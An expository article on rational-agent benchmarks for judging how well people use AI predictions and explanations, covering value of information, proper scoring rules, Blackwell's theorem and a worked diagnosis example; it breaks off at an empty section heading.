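# Rational-agent benchmarks for the use of AI explanations, and how people compare with them

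## Decision problems and the rational agent

In an AI-advised decision, a person decides after seeing an AI system's recommendation. For example, a physician reads a patient's file together with a model's risk score, or a participant in an experiment sees an algorithm's prediction and then predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested. Designers often add an explanation of how or why the system made its prediction. A rational-agent benchmark measures how well people could use all this information. It is the expected payoff of an idealised decision-maker who has the same information, knows how it relates to the truth, and always takes the best action. The idea comes from statistical decision theory, and researchers in human-computer interaction have adopted it to judge experiments on AI advice.

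Explanations come in a few main kinds. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce feature weights, which are numbers for how much each input (a patient's age, a word in a review) contributed to the prediction. Example-based explanations show a case similar to the current one, either the nearest with the same predicted label or the nearest with a different one. A written rationale is a few sentences, typically from a language model, explaining the prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat every kind as additional evidence, valuable insofar as it makes better decisions possible.

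Establishing whether explanations improve decisions is harder than it looks. The usual experiment compares a group that sees only the AI's prediction with one that also sees an explanation. Suppose the first group is right on 60 per cent of cases and the second on 62. Those two points may be nearly all the improvement the task allowed, or a small part of it. We cannot tell which from the comparison alone, because it does not show what score people could have achieved by using the information perfectly, or what they could have scored without looking at the individual case.

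Null results are just as hard to interpret. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right on roughly 67 to 76 per cent of the cases. Three quarters of the participants also read a rationale in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, although people followed the AI more often with a neutral rationale than with none. The participants may have failed to use helpful information in the rationales, or the rationales may have contained hardly any. The same doubt applies to small losses. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy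 on cases where the AI was right fell from 64.8 per cent before the explanation to 62.0 per cent after it, but the sample was small enough for chance to account for the drop.

Leaving out the payoff people could earn without the information can mislead as badly as leaving out the optimal payoff. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) re-examined a well-regarded experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people used displays of predicted bus arrivals to choose when to go to the stop. With one of the displays, about 80 per cent of decisions earned more than 90 per cent of the optimal payoff. But Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who never looked at any display, and always left at the same well-chosen time, would have earned 92.1, 90.1 and 96.4 per cent of the optimum in the experiment's three scenarios.

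### The parts of a decision problem

Finding the floor and the ceiling requires first writing the task as a decision problem. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) illustrates the parts of such a problem with a traveller who must decide whether to book a flight.

The *state*, θ, is the fact that affects the payoff but is unknown when the decision is made, here whether the flight will be delayed. The *actions*, a, are the person's options, here to book or not to book. The *scoring rule* S(a, θ) gives the payoff of each action in each state. In the example, the payoff is 0.5 for booking a punctual flight, −1 for booking a delayed one, −0.5 for passing up a punctual one and 0.8 for avoiding a delayed one. The *signal*, v, is whatever the decision-maker sees before acting, such as the carrier, the departure time, the recent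 record of delays, the AI's prediction and any explanation of it. The *joint distribution* π(v, θ) gives the probability that each signal occurs together with each state. It is also called the data-generating model or the information model. Summing it over all signals gives the prior, p(θ), which is how common each state is.

The scoring rule needs to give outcomes numerical values, because a ranking alone may not determine the best action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. If being dry without an umbrella is worth 10, being dry with one 5 and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4.

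Many tasks can be treated as decision problems, as long as more than one state is possible and there is a truth against which to score the answer. A study of how a chart makes people feel does not qualify, because it has no such truth.

The running example is a diagnosis. A patient either has a condition or does not, and two tests give four equally likely combinations of results. The probability of the condition is 0.9 if both tests are positive, 0.7 if only the first is, 0.4 if only the second is, and 0.1 if neither is. A correct diagnosis has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected payoff equals accuracy. Multiplying each probability by the 0.25 chance of its combination gives the joint distribution.

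| Positive tests | With condition | Without condition | Probability of condition | Best diagnosis | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.9 | Condition | 0.9 |
| First only | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.7 | Condition | 0.7 |
| Second only | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.4 | No condition | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.1 | No condition | 0.9 |

### Benchmark, baseline and value of information

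The rational agent is an idealised decision-maker who knows the joint distribution and for whom thinking costs nothing. On seeing a signal, this agent moves from the prior to a posterior belief by Bayes' rule:

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / π(v)

where π(v) is the overall probability of the signal. After two positive tests, that is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.025) = 0.9. The agent then works out the expected payoff of each action under q and takes the action for which it is highest. This need not be the action that fits the likelier state. With the traveller's payoffs, booking has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1.5q and not booking one of −0.5 + 1.3q, where q is now the probability of a delay. The two are equal at about 0.36. A flight with a 40 per cent chance of delay is therefore one to pass up, even though it will probably leave on time.

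Averaging the agent's payoff over all the signals that might turn up gives the *benchmark*:

R(V) = E[ max over a of E[S(a, θ) | v] ]

The inner expectation is over states, given the signal; the outer one is over signals. The *baseline* is what the same agent expects to earn without the signals of the individual case, when there is nothing for it but to pick one action and stick to it:

R(∅) = max over a of E[S(a, θ)]

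The difference between them is the *value of information*, Δ = R(V) − R(∅).

For the patient, the prior probability of the condition is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.525. Diagnosing it in everyone is right 52.5 per cent of the time and diagnosing it in no one is right 47.5 per cent of the time, so the baseline is the larger figure, 0.525. With the test results, the agent diagnoses the condition whenever the first test is positive and rules it out otherwise, which gives a benchmark of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.775. The value of information is 0.775 − 0.525 = 0.25.

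The baseline and benchmark show how large the two-point improvement is. If doctors with these test results go from 0.60 to 0.62 once they also see an explanation, they have moved from 30 to 38 per cent of the way between baseline and benchmark, and most of the possible improvement remains. If they only ever see the second test, a positive result means a probability of 0.65 and a negative one 0.4. The benchmark then falls to (0.65 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.625, and the same accuracy of 0.62 is almost the highest achievable.

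Nobody who sees the same signals can have a higher expected payoff than the benchmark, because the rational agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff for each signal. A participant may still beat it by luck over twenty cases. The bound also depends on the signal including everything the person knows. A physician who has examined the patient may know things that no data set contains, and the calculation then has to include them. The value of information cannot be negative, because the agent can ignore a signal.

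The baseline matters as much as the benchmark, and Wu and colleagues describe it as new to research on visualisation, which usually compares people only with the best possible performance. Random guessing would be a poor baseline. If nine patients in ten had a condition, a doctor who guessed at random would be right half the time, while one who diagnosed it in everyone would be right 90 per cent of the time without any information about individual patients. Participants whose expected payoff exceeds the baseline must have gained some information from the signals. If their payoff is below it, the scores alone do not rule out that they gained none. In studies of reliance, where people have their own judgement as well as the AI's, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the better of always following the AI and always following the human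 as the corresponding baseline.

### Scoring beliefs as well as actions

Experimenters sometimes ask for a probability, such as how likely a patient is to have the condition, instead of a choice. The reported probability is then the action, and a scoring rule determines its score. The rule is *proper* if people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper rule as strictly proper if no other report has an equally high expected score.

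Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward doctors for misreporting their beliefs. Let θ be 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not, let p be the reported probability, and let the score be 1 − |p − θ|. A doctor who believes the probability is 0.7 then has an expected score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Squaring the distance |p − θ| fixes this. For a doctor whose belief is q, the expected value of 1 − (p − θ)² is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the expected score is highest when p = q.

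Any payoff function converts into a proper scoring rule. Take the reported belief, find the action that would be best if that belief were true, and pay out what this action earns in the actual state:

Ŝ(p, θ) = S(a*(p), θ), where a*(p) is the best action under belief p

Honest reporting is optimal here because it leads to the action that is best given the person's beliefs, while a false report leads either to the same action or to a worse one. Converted in this way, the accuracy payoff in the diagnosis example gives 1 for a report above 0.5 when the condition is present, 1 for a report of 0.5 or below when it is absent, and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, because different reports, such as 0.7 and 0.9, can lead to the same diagnosis and so receive the same payoff.

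Wu and colleagues work through the conversion for a person who must decide whether to salt a car park on a winter night. The person loses 100 points if the car park is unsalted and it freezes, and 10 points if it is salted and it does not freeze. The expected losses are equal when the probability of freezing, p, satisfies 100p = 10(1 − p). This gives p = 1/11, which Wu and colleagues put at 0.1. The forecast's average is always 5 °C, but its spread varies, so that the chance of frost is equally likely to be 0.62, 4.78, 10.56 or 15.87 per cent. Without a forecast, the agent uses the average chance, about 8 per cent, and never salts, for an expected score of −7.96. An agent who sees the spread salts on the two riskier kinds of night and has an expected score of −5.69, so the value of information is 2.27 points. A display of the average temperature alone has no value, because the average is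 the same every night.

The calculation also shows how small the incentive to use the forecast can be. If participants receive a dollar per trial plus a cent per point, reading the forecast perfectly raises their expected pay from 92 cents to a little over 94, and few people would study a chart for that. In the bus experiment, the reward for consulting the display was likewise less than a tenth of what a participant could earn by ignoring it, whereas in a fantasy-sports experiment by Kale and colleagues it was nearly a third. When the incentive is very small, poor performance may be weak evidence about the display.

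The value of a signal, whether a test or an explanation, also depends on the scoring rule, so it is defined only for a specific decision problem. Under accuracy, a doctor who has the first test gains nothing from the second, because its result never changes the diagnosis. Under the squared-distance score, which treats a reported probability of 0.7 differently from one of 0.9, adding the second test raises the benchmark from 0.826 to 0.843.

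### Where the benchmark comes from

The rational agent in these calculations is the one Leonard Savage described in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as though maximising expected utility under a single set of probabilities. Philosophers still argue about whether a rational person must satisfy those axioms.

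David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions, a decision-maker using it can achieve every pattern of expected losses achievable with the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that this ordering agrees with one based on garbling, in which the poorer signal can be produced from the richer one without knowing the state. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper scoring rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and during the 1970s they became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

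Wu and colleagues combined these pieces in 2023 to evaluate charts. Several of the same researchers then applied the method to AI advice, first to when people should follow a recommendation and then to explanations. The central quantity has since appeared elsewhere in much the same form. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss from using it optimally. It distinguishes this from what people achieve with the signal, since they may misread an AI's recommendation or give it too much or too little weight.

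## Why a fully informed rational agent gains nothing from an explanation

A rational agent makes the best possible use of whatever it sees, which might seem to make it the ideal reader of an explanation. Guo and colleagues proved that the most common kind of explanation is worthless to it. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute their feature weights from the case's features and the model's prediction. An agent who already has the features and the prediction has the same expected payoff with the explanation as without it. If X stands for the features, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for an explanation that is a function of the two, z = E(x, ŷ), then

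R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

In the diagnosis example, suppose an AI system uses both tests and predicts "condition" if either is positive. Its prediction differs from the best diagnosis only when the second test alone is positive. In that case it is right 40 per cent of the time instead of 60, so its overall accuracy is 0.725. Each "condition" prediction comes with an explanation that identifies the main test behind it. This is the first test if that test is positive, and otherwise the second.

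An agent who sees only the prediction does best by following it, which gives an accuracy of 0.725. Seeing the explanation as well raises this agent's accuracy to 0.775. If the explanation names the first test, the probability of the condition is 0.8 and the agent follows the AI, but if it names the second, the probability is only 0.4 and the agent overrules the AI. An agent who sees both test results already has an accuracy of 0.775 without the explanation, and knows which test the explanation will name before reading it.

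### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

The proof rests on the idea of a garbling. A signal V₂ is a garbling of V₁ if someone who has V₁ but does not know the state can produce V₂ from it, rolling dice if necessary. Anyone can turn a risk score of 73 per cent into the word "high", but nobody can turn "high" back into 73 per cent. A nurse who copies out test results and gets one in ten wrong also produces a garbling, provided the slips are as likely for sick patients as for healthy ones. In symbols, following QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*,

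π(v₂ | θ) = Σ over v₁ of Q(v₂ | v₁) π(v₁ | θ)

where Q(v₂ | v₁) is the probability of producing v₂ on seeing v₁. The state θ does not appear in Q, which is the whole content of the definition. The AI's prediction is a garbling of the two tests, since Q turns three of the four combinations into "condition" and the fourth into "no condition", with certainty.

An agent who sees only a garbled signal holds an average of the beliefs it would have formed from the original signals. For example, an agent who sees only the AI's answer, "condition", can't distinguish patients whose probabilities of having the condition are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, so it assigns each of them the average, 0.667. As QuantEcon puts it, a garbling can only pull beliefs towards the prior.

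Blackwell's theorem connects this to payoffs:

V₂ is a garbling of V₁ if and only if R(V₁) ≥ R(V₂) in every decision problem

"Every decision problem" here means every set of actions, every scoring rule and every prior, with the probabilities of the signals in each state held fixed. One direction has a short proof. Suppose an agent has a rule for acting on V₂. If the agent sees V₁ instead, it can use Q to draw a synthetic V₂ and apply the rule to that. The synthetic signal has the same distribution as the real one in each state, so the expected payoff is the same. V₁ is therefore at least as good as V₂, and there may be a better rule that uses V₁ directly.

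The converse is that if one signal is at least as good as another in every decision problem, the second can be produced from the first. This is much harder to prove, but the result about explanations needs only the easier direction. Blackwell proved the converse in 1951 only for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in 1953.

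For most pairs of signals, which one is more valuable depends on the payoffs. When the payoff is accuracy, the first test alone is worth more than the AI's prediction, 0.775 against 0.725. But suppose that missing the condition loses 5 points and treating a healthy patient loses 1, so treatment is better whenever the probability of the condition exceeds one in six. After the first test, that probability is either 0.8 or 0.25, so the agent treats everyone, for an expected loss of 0.475. With the AI's prediction instead, the expected loss is 0.375, because a "no condition" prediction lowers the probability to 0.1 and the agent withholds treatment. The ranking can reverse because neither signal is a garbling of the other. But no change of payoffs can make an explanation valuable to an agent who already has the features and the prediction.

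### The proof and its corollary

The proof shows that the signal with the explanation and the signal without it are garblings of each other. In any state θ, the probability of seeing particular features, a prediction and an explanation together is

π(x, ŷ, z | θ) = π(z | x, ŷ, θ) · π(x, ŷ | θ)

Because z is a function of x and ŷ, the first factor on the right is, in every state, 1 if z is the explanation that the method returns for this case and 0 otherwise. It can therefore serve as Q, so (X, Ŷ, Z) is a garbling of (X, Ŷ). By Blackwell's theorem, R(X, Ŷ) ≥ R(X, Ŷ, Z).

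In the other direction, the agent can simply throw the explanation away:

π(x, ŷ | θ) = Σ over z of π(x, ŷ, z | θ)

This makes (X, Ŷ) a garbling of (X, Ŷ, Z), so R(X, Ŷ, Z) ≥ R(X, Ŷ). The two benchmarks must be equal.

Guo and colleagues state Blackwell's theorem informally, requiring only that the second signal's probabilities be some function of the first's. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because an arbitrary function could turn the probabilities of a poor test into those of a perfect one. The function must be a garbling, and both functions in their proof are garblings, so their result still holds.

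Bayes' rule gives the same result. The factor π(z | x, ŷ, θ) is the same for every state, so it cancels when the agent computes its posterior belief. A doctor who sees that only the second test is positive puts the probability of the condition at 0.4. When she then reads that the AI predicts "condition", chiefly because of the second test, her probability stays at 0.4, so her best action doesn't change.

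The proof also covers randomized explanations. In a task of spotting fake reviews, Guo and colleagues include a heatmap that highlights ten random words. The first factor is then a probability between 0 and 1, but it is still the same in every state because the choice of words does not depend on whether the review is fake.

The corollary is that the prediction is worthless too for an agent who sees everything the model sees. The prediction is itself a function of the features, ŷ = f(x), so the same argument gives

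R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ) = R(X)

The agent does not need to know how the model works, as long as it knows how the features relate to the truth. An agent with both test results has an accuracy of 0.775 whether the AI is excellent, mediocre or switched off.

A better explanation method therefore cannot raise the upper bound on performance in an experiment. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, calls this bound a property of the task, since an explanation can at best help people extract what the inputs and outputs already contain. In their 2024 work on reliance, Guo and colleagues left explanations out of the rational agent's signal, reasoning that explanations would not change its action.

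### Where the premises fail

The result depends on four premises, each of which fails in some ordinary situation: the agent sees all the model's inputs, the explanation adds no outside facts, the agent knows the joint distribution, and processing information takes no time or effort.

**The agent sees all the inputs.** A model may use records that a doctor has no time or permission to read. She can then learn something about those records from its prediction, and may learn more from an explanation, depending on what information she already has. In the diagnosis example, an agent who makes the best use of each signal achieves the following accuracy.

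| Tests the agent sees | No AI | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| Second only | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| First only | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The same prediction is worth 20 points to an agent with no test results, 10 points to one with the second test and nothing to one with the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* concludes more generally that AI assistance should usually be judged by the joint value of the AI's and the human's signals rather than by the AI's value on its own. The explanation never raises accuracy above 0.775, the level an agent reaches with both tests, because it contains no information that the tests lack. It matches the tests here only because the payoff is accuracy. Under the squared-distance score, an agent with the prediction and the explanation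 earns 0.838, and one with both tests earns 0.843.

Explanations can also show whether two advisers are relying on the same evidence. Suppose the prior probability of a disease is 0.5, and two specialists each revise it to 0.8. If both have read the same scan, the probability remains 0.8. If each has relied on an independent test, the odds multiply to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the probability is 0.94. A listener cannot tell which case applies from the two numbers alone, but might be able to from the specialists' reasons. *Tell Me Why* (2025) models experts who speak in turn, where each expert's information has a part that earlier experts have already revealed and a part that is new. A listener can separate the two parts by comparing the experts' rationales, but not from a single rationale alone.

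If the doctor knows things that the model does not, R(X) no longer bounds her performance. But the explanation is still a function of things she can see, so it adds nothing for a rational agent in her place.

Researchers can also violate the first premise by accident when they estimate a benchmark from data. Every chest radiograph is unique, so an agent who learned the joint distribution from one patient per image would appear to know every diagnosis for certain. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar images and treat each group as a single signal. But if the AI and the explanation method still use the original images, a heatmap may contain detail that the grouping discarded. The heatmap is then no longer a garbling of what the agent sees, and people who are shown the original images may outperform the calculated benchmark.

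**The explanation brings in no outside facts.** A language model that searches for documents and cites them may break this premise. Suppose its answer quotes an old discharge letter that is missing from the patient's file. Suppose also that a third of the patients with only the second test positive have such a letter, and that the probability of the condition is 0.8 for them and 0.2 for the rest. The agent's accuracy on patients with only the second test positive then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and its overall accuracy from 0.775 to 0.825. By contrast, a rationale that the model writes from the file alone is a garbling of the file and doesn't help the agent. General medical knowledge in the rationale doesn't help either, because the agent knows the joint distribution and therefore already knows how test results relate to disease.

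The premise also fails when the model itself is the unknown. In one task that Guo and colleagues analyse, an auditor has to decide whether a language model was trained on toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's continuation and descriptions of internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler patterns. Two models may continue a prompt in the same words while their internal activity differs. An explanation of that activity therefore depends on which model is under audit, and this is the state the auditor wants to know. The first factor in the proof then varies with the state, so the argument fails, and the explanation can be valuable even to a perfect reasoner.

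**The agent knows the joint distribution.** A doctor who sees both test results may not know how either relates to the condition. The AI's developers fitted it to past patients she has never seen, so its prediction gives her evidence about that relationship. If she knows that the AI is right 72.5 per cent of the time, she can follow it and be right 20 percentage points more often than if she diagnosed the condition in everyone. An explanation may teach her something more, such as that the model gives the first test more weight. She may reason as well as the ideal agent and lack only its knowledge, so an explanation can help even people who reason well.

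The rational agent can compute any function of the features, including the prediction and the explanation, without limits on time or computing power. The same assumption lies behind the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about a target. QuantEcon points out that this theorem and Blackwell's use the same mathematical operation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that such results mislead when the observer has limited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. In the classical theory, it gained almost no information, because everything it learned follows from the rules and a short learning algorithm.

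Finzi and colleagues write about training data for AI models, but their point also applies to explanations. An outline drawn around a shadow on a radiograph is a function of the pixels, so it gives an unlimited reasoner no new information. But a radiologist with thirty seconds for the image might miss the shadow without the outline.

### What an explanation can do for imperfect agents

Under this proposition, explanations may still help people, but anyone who expects an explanation of this kind to improve decisions is assuming that its users differ from the fully informed rational agent. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark*, Hullman describes the help as indirect, in that the explanation "unlocks" information already in the features. How this might work depends on how users fall short of the rational agent, and Guo and colleagues describe three possibilities.

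A *misinformed* agent acts optimally on a garbled version of the features. Suppose a doctor misreads the first test one time in five but reads the second correctly. Her best possible accuracy is then 0.665 instead of 0.775. The AI's prediction raises it to 0.725, and an explanation that names the main test raises it to 0.775 if she reads the explanation correctly. This requires the explanation to be easier to use than the features themselves. Guo and colleagues argue that people who present explanations assume this without saying so. The theory cannot settle whether it is true of a given method, because that depends on the human readers.

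A *misoptimising* agent has the right beliefs but does not always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. The formal model is a softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but never certain. The explanation helps this agent judge how likely the AI is to be right, and so how much weight to give its recommendation. Guo and colleagues suggest a rule in which the agent adopts the AI's recommendation with a probability equal to the recommendation's chance of being correct, and otherwise uses its own unreliable choice.

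In a simplified case, a doctor picks the worse of two diagnoses one time in five. Working alone, she has an accuracy of 0.665. This rises to 0.714 if she applies the rule knowing only how often each prediction is correct, and to 0.733 if she also uses the explanation. It is a little odd to assume that someone who cannot reliably pick the better of two diagnoses would get these weights exactly right. A shortcut that Guo and colleagues also mention is more realistic. The person checks whether she would have relied on the features that the explanation highlights.

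An *uninformed* agent knows nothing about how the features, or the AI's predictions, relate to the truth. If this agent changes its mind only when its own knowledge gives it a reason to, it gains nothing from hearing that the second test was decisive, because it cannot tell whether that makes the prediction more or less likely to be right. To help, the explanation would have to include information about the state itself. For example, the agent would have enough information to overrule the AI if it were told "Condition, chiefly because of the second test; such predictions are right 40 per cent of the time". Some researchers hold that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the prediction. Guo and colleagues consider this too strict, since some prior knowledge of the task can be enough.

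Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) use causal diagrams to reach a similar conclusion in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They distinguish three things a person might understand: the true relation between inputs and labels, the model's relation between them, and where the two differ, which is where the model makes errors. Most methods derive explanations from the model's relation. The paper shows that such explanations can improve people's understanding of the model, but cannot improve their understanding of the true relation or of the model's errors without assumptions about people's intuitions. By intuitions they mean knowledge specific to the task, such as where the prostate lies in a scan, or the belief that older defendants reoffend less often.

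Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they staged the AI's behaviour to control which intuitions people could use. Participants agreed with the AI more often when the researchers had removed their intuitions, and also when the explanation fitted the intuitions they had. The researchers acknowledge that this does not directly test their theorems. Agreement is also not the same as accuracy, because the intuitions may be wrong. For example, a doctor might believe that the second test is reliable and the first is misleading. Without an explanation, she follows the AI and is right 72.5 per cent of the time. With one, she follows the AI when the explanation names the second test and overrules it when the explanation names the first. She is then right 42.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than if she diagnosed the condition in everyone.

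## Measuring how much an explanation could be worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues define three quantities that can help people choose between explanations and interpret experiments. A fully informed rational agent gains nothing from an ordinary explanation, so its gain can't be used for either purpose.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | How much could information about the individual case improve decisions? | R(X) − R(∅) |
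| Human-complementary value | How much of that information is missing from people's unaided decisions? | R(X) − R(A) |
| Behavioural value | How much does showing people the explanation improve their decisions? | B(with) − B(without) |

X stands for the features, A for the decisions people make without help, and B for the average payoff people earn, with or without the explanation. R(A) is the payoff of a rational agent who sees only A and knows how A relates to the truth.

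The theoretic value requires only a data set of past cases, the complementary value also requires a sample of unaided decisions, and the behavioural value requires an experiment. Jessica Hullman recommends calculating them in that order and running the experiment only if the first two are high. If the experiment then gives a disappointing result, the reason is less likely to be that no explanation could have helped with the task.

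### Theoretic value

The theoretic value is the value of information with the features as the signal. For the two diagnostic tests, it is 0.775 − 0.525 = 0.25. The explanation does not appear in the formula, so every explanation for a task has the same theoretic value, even a heatmap of ten random words.

Guo and colleagues defend this as deliberate. An explanation can help an imperfect reader use information that is already in the features, up to everything the features contain. Scoring an explanation instead by how well someone could decide from it alone can undervalue a useful one. Suppose a doctor sees the same note beside every prediction that the model is right 72.5 per cent of the time. The note is worth nothing alone, because it is identical for every patient. But it may lead a doctor who knows that the first test is right 77.5 per cent of the time to follow the test when it disagrees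 with the model.

There is therefore reason to choose another task when the theoretic value is low, but a high value is not evidence for any particular explanation.

Guo and colleagues judge whether the value is high by comparing it with the baseline, but this comparison depends on which outcome is given a payoff of zero. With a payoff of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, the value is 48 per cent of the baseline. If the payoffs are 0 and −1 instead, the decision is the same and the value is still 0.25, but the baseline becomes −0.475 and the percentage loses its meaning. A ratio of two values, such as the complementary value divided by the theoretic value, does not have this problem.

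To distinguish between explanations, Guo and colleagues split the theoretic value into two parts, where Z is the explanation:

independent part = R(Z) − R(∅)

contextual part = R(X) − R(Z)

The independent part is what a rational agent would gain from seeing only the explanation. The contextual part is what the agent would still have to get from the features. An explanation with a large independent part can help a reader who barely looks at the case. If the contextual part is large, the explanation helps only if it prompts the reader to go back to the features.

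### What people's decisions already contain

An explanation may contain a lot of information that its readers already use. Guo, Hartline and Hullman proposed a way to detect this in an earlier workshop paper with Wu, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Any information that people use should eventually show up as variation in their decisions, so giving those decisions to a rational agent measures how much useful information they contain.

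Consider a person who looks only at the second test and diagnoses the condition when it is positive. These decisions reveal the second test's result and nothing more, so R(A) = 0.625. The complementary value is 0.775 − 0.625 = 0.15. It splits in the same way as the theoretic value, except that the agent now starts with the person's decisions:

independent part = R(A, Z) − R(A)

contextual part = R(X) − R(A, Z)

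The table compares three explanations for this person. One reports the result of the second test. Another names the main test behind a "condition" prediction, as before, and is blank when the AI predicts "no condition". The last reports only whether the two tests agree.

| Explanation | Worth alone | Left in the features | Added to this person's decisions | Still left in the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
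| Reports the second test | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Names the main test | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Reports whether the tests agree | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

Reporting the second test is worth 0.10 on its own but adds nothing for this person, who has already used it. Naming the main test adds 0.15, because it reveals whether the first test is positive. Part of this gain comes from the AI's prediction, which anyone who sees the explanation can infer. The prediction alone would raise the benchmark for this person from 0.625 to 0.725, so naming the main test adds only 0.05 when the screen already shows the prediction.

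Knowing only whether the tests agree is worthless, because the probability of the condition is 0.5 if they agree and 0.55 if they do not, so diagnosing it in everyone remains the best policy. But someone who also knows the second result can work out the first, and so knows both. Guo, Hartline and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two random bits are each worthless alone but together determine the state. An evaluator who ranked explanations by their independent theoretic value would discard such signals. To avoid this, the workshop paper averages a signal's contribution over every combination of the other signals, which gives its Shapley value.

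A companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), applies the same subtraction to any signal and any decision-maker. It measures what an AI's predictions add to human decisions and what human decisions add to the AI's predictions, and it introduces an explanation method, ILIV-SHAP, based on this quantity. A small result can mean either that the signal has little to do with the state or that the decision-maker has already used the information in it. Calculating the signal's value on its own distinguishes these cases, unless the signal has value only in combination with others.

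### Private knowledge

People may also know things that aren't in the data, in which case R(X) is too low to be an upper bound. Guo and colleagues use people's decisions as a stand-in for this private knowledge. They compare R(X) with R(X, A), the benchmark that uses both the features and the decisions. If R(X, A) is higher, the decisions contain information that the features lack, and R(X, A) becomes the upper bound.

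Suppose a doctor remembers the old discharge letters from the earlier example, which are missing from the file. Among patients who test positive only on the second test, she diagnoses the condition in exactly those who have a letter. The benchmark is 0.775 with the tests alone and 0.825 with the tests and her decisions together.

The stand-in is imperfect because information that doesn't change a decision can't be inferred from it. A doctor who reads both tests and aims for accuracy makes the same diagnoses as one who reads only the first. If an evaluator applies the squared-distance score to her yes-or-no diagnoses, she will seem to lack information from the second test, even though she has read it. Asking her for probabilities would avoid this.

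Decisions can also predict outcomes for reasons other than knowledge. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proves that data on actions and outcomes cannot in general show that people target their actions expertly. An adviser's help may change how a student does, so a link between help and success need not reflect private insight. The study therefore also uses the advisers' notes about their meetings with students. Diagnosis is an easier case because a doctor's opinion does not change whether the patient has the condition.

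### Behavioural value

The behavioural value is the average effect of the explanation in an experiment that randomly assigns people to see it or not. Everyone sees the features and the AI's prediction, so the difference between the groups measures the explanation's effect. Guo and colleagues note that typical study designs also need a statistical model that adjusts for the order of the trials and differences between participants.

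Comparing this effect with the other two quantities shows how large it is. In the diagnosis example, if an explanation raises someone's accuracy from 0.625 to 0.70, its behavioural value is 0.075, which is 30 per cent of the theoretic value and half of the complementary value for a person who uses only the second test.

The behavioural value can be negative, since an explanation may mislead people. It can also exceed the theoretic value, but only when people without the explanation do worse than the baseline. For example, a person who reads the second test backwards, diagnosing the condition when the test is negative, is right only 37.5 per cent of the time. If an explanation raised that to 77.5 per cent, its behavioural value would be 0.40, compared with a theoretic value of 0.25. Guo and colleagues see such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common the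 condition is could have improved their decisions.

The same example shows that a person can improve by more than the complementary value. A rational agent who knows about the habit can reverse every decision and be right 62.5 per cent of the time, so R(A) is 0.625, the same as for someone who reads the test correctly. The complementary value is again 0.15. The person could gain the other 0.25 of the possible improvement by making better use of information they already have. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes the related point that experts can contribute information no algorithm could capture, even when their predictions are much less accurate than an algorithm's.

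### Estimating the benchmark from data

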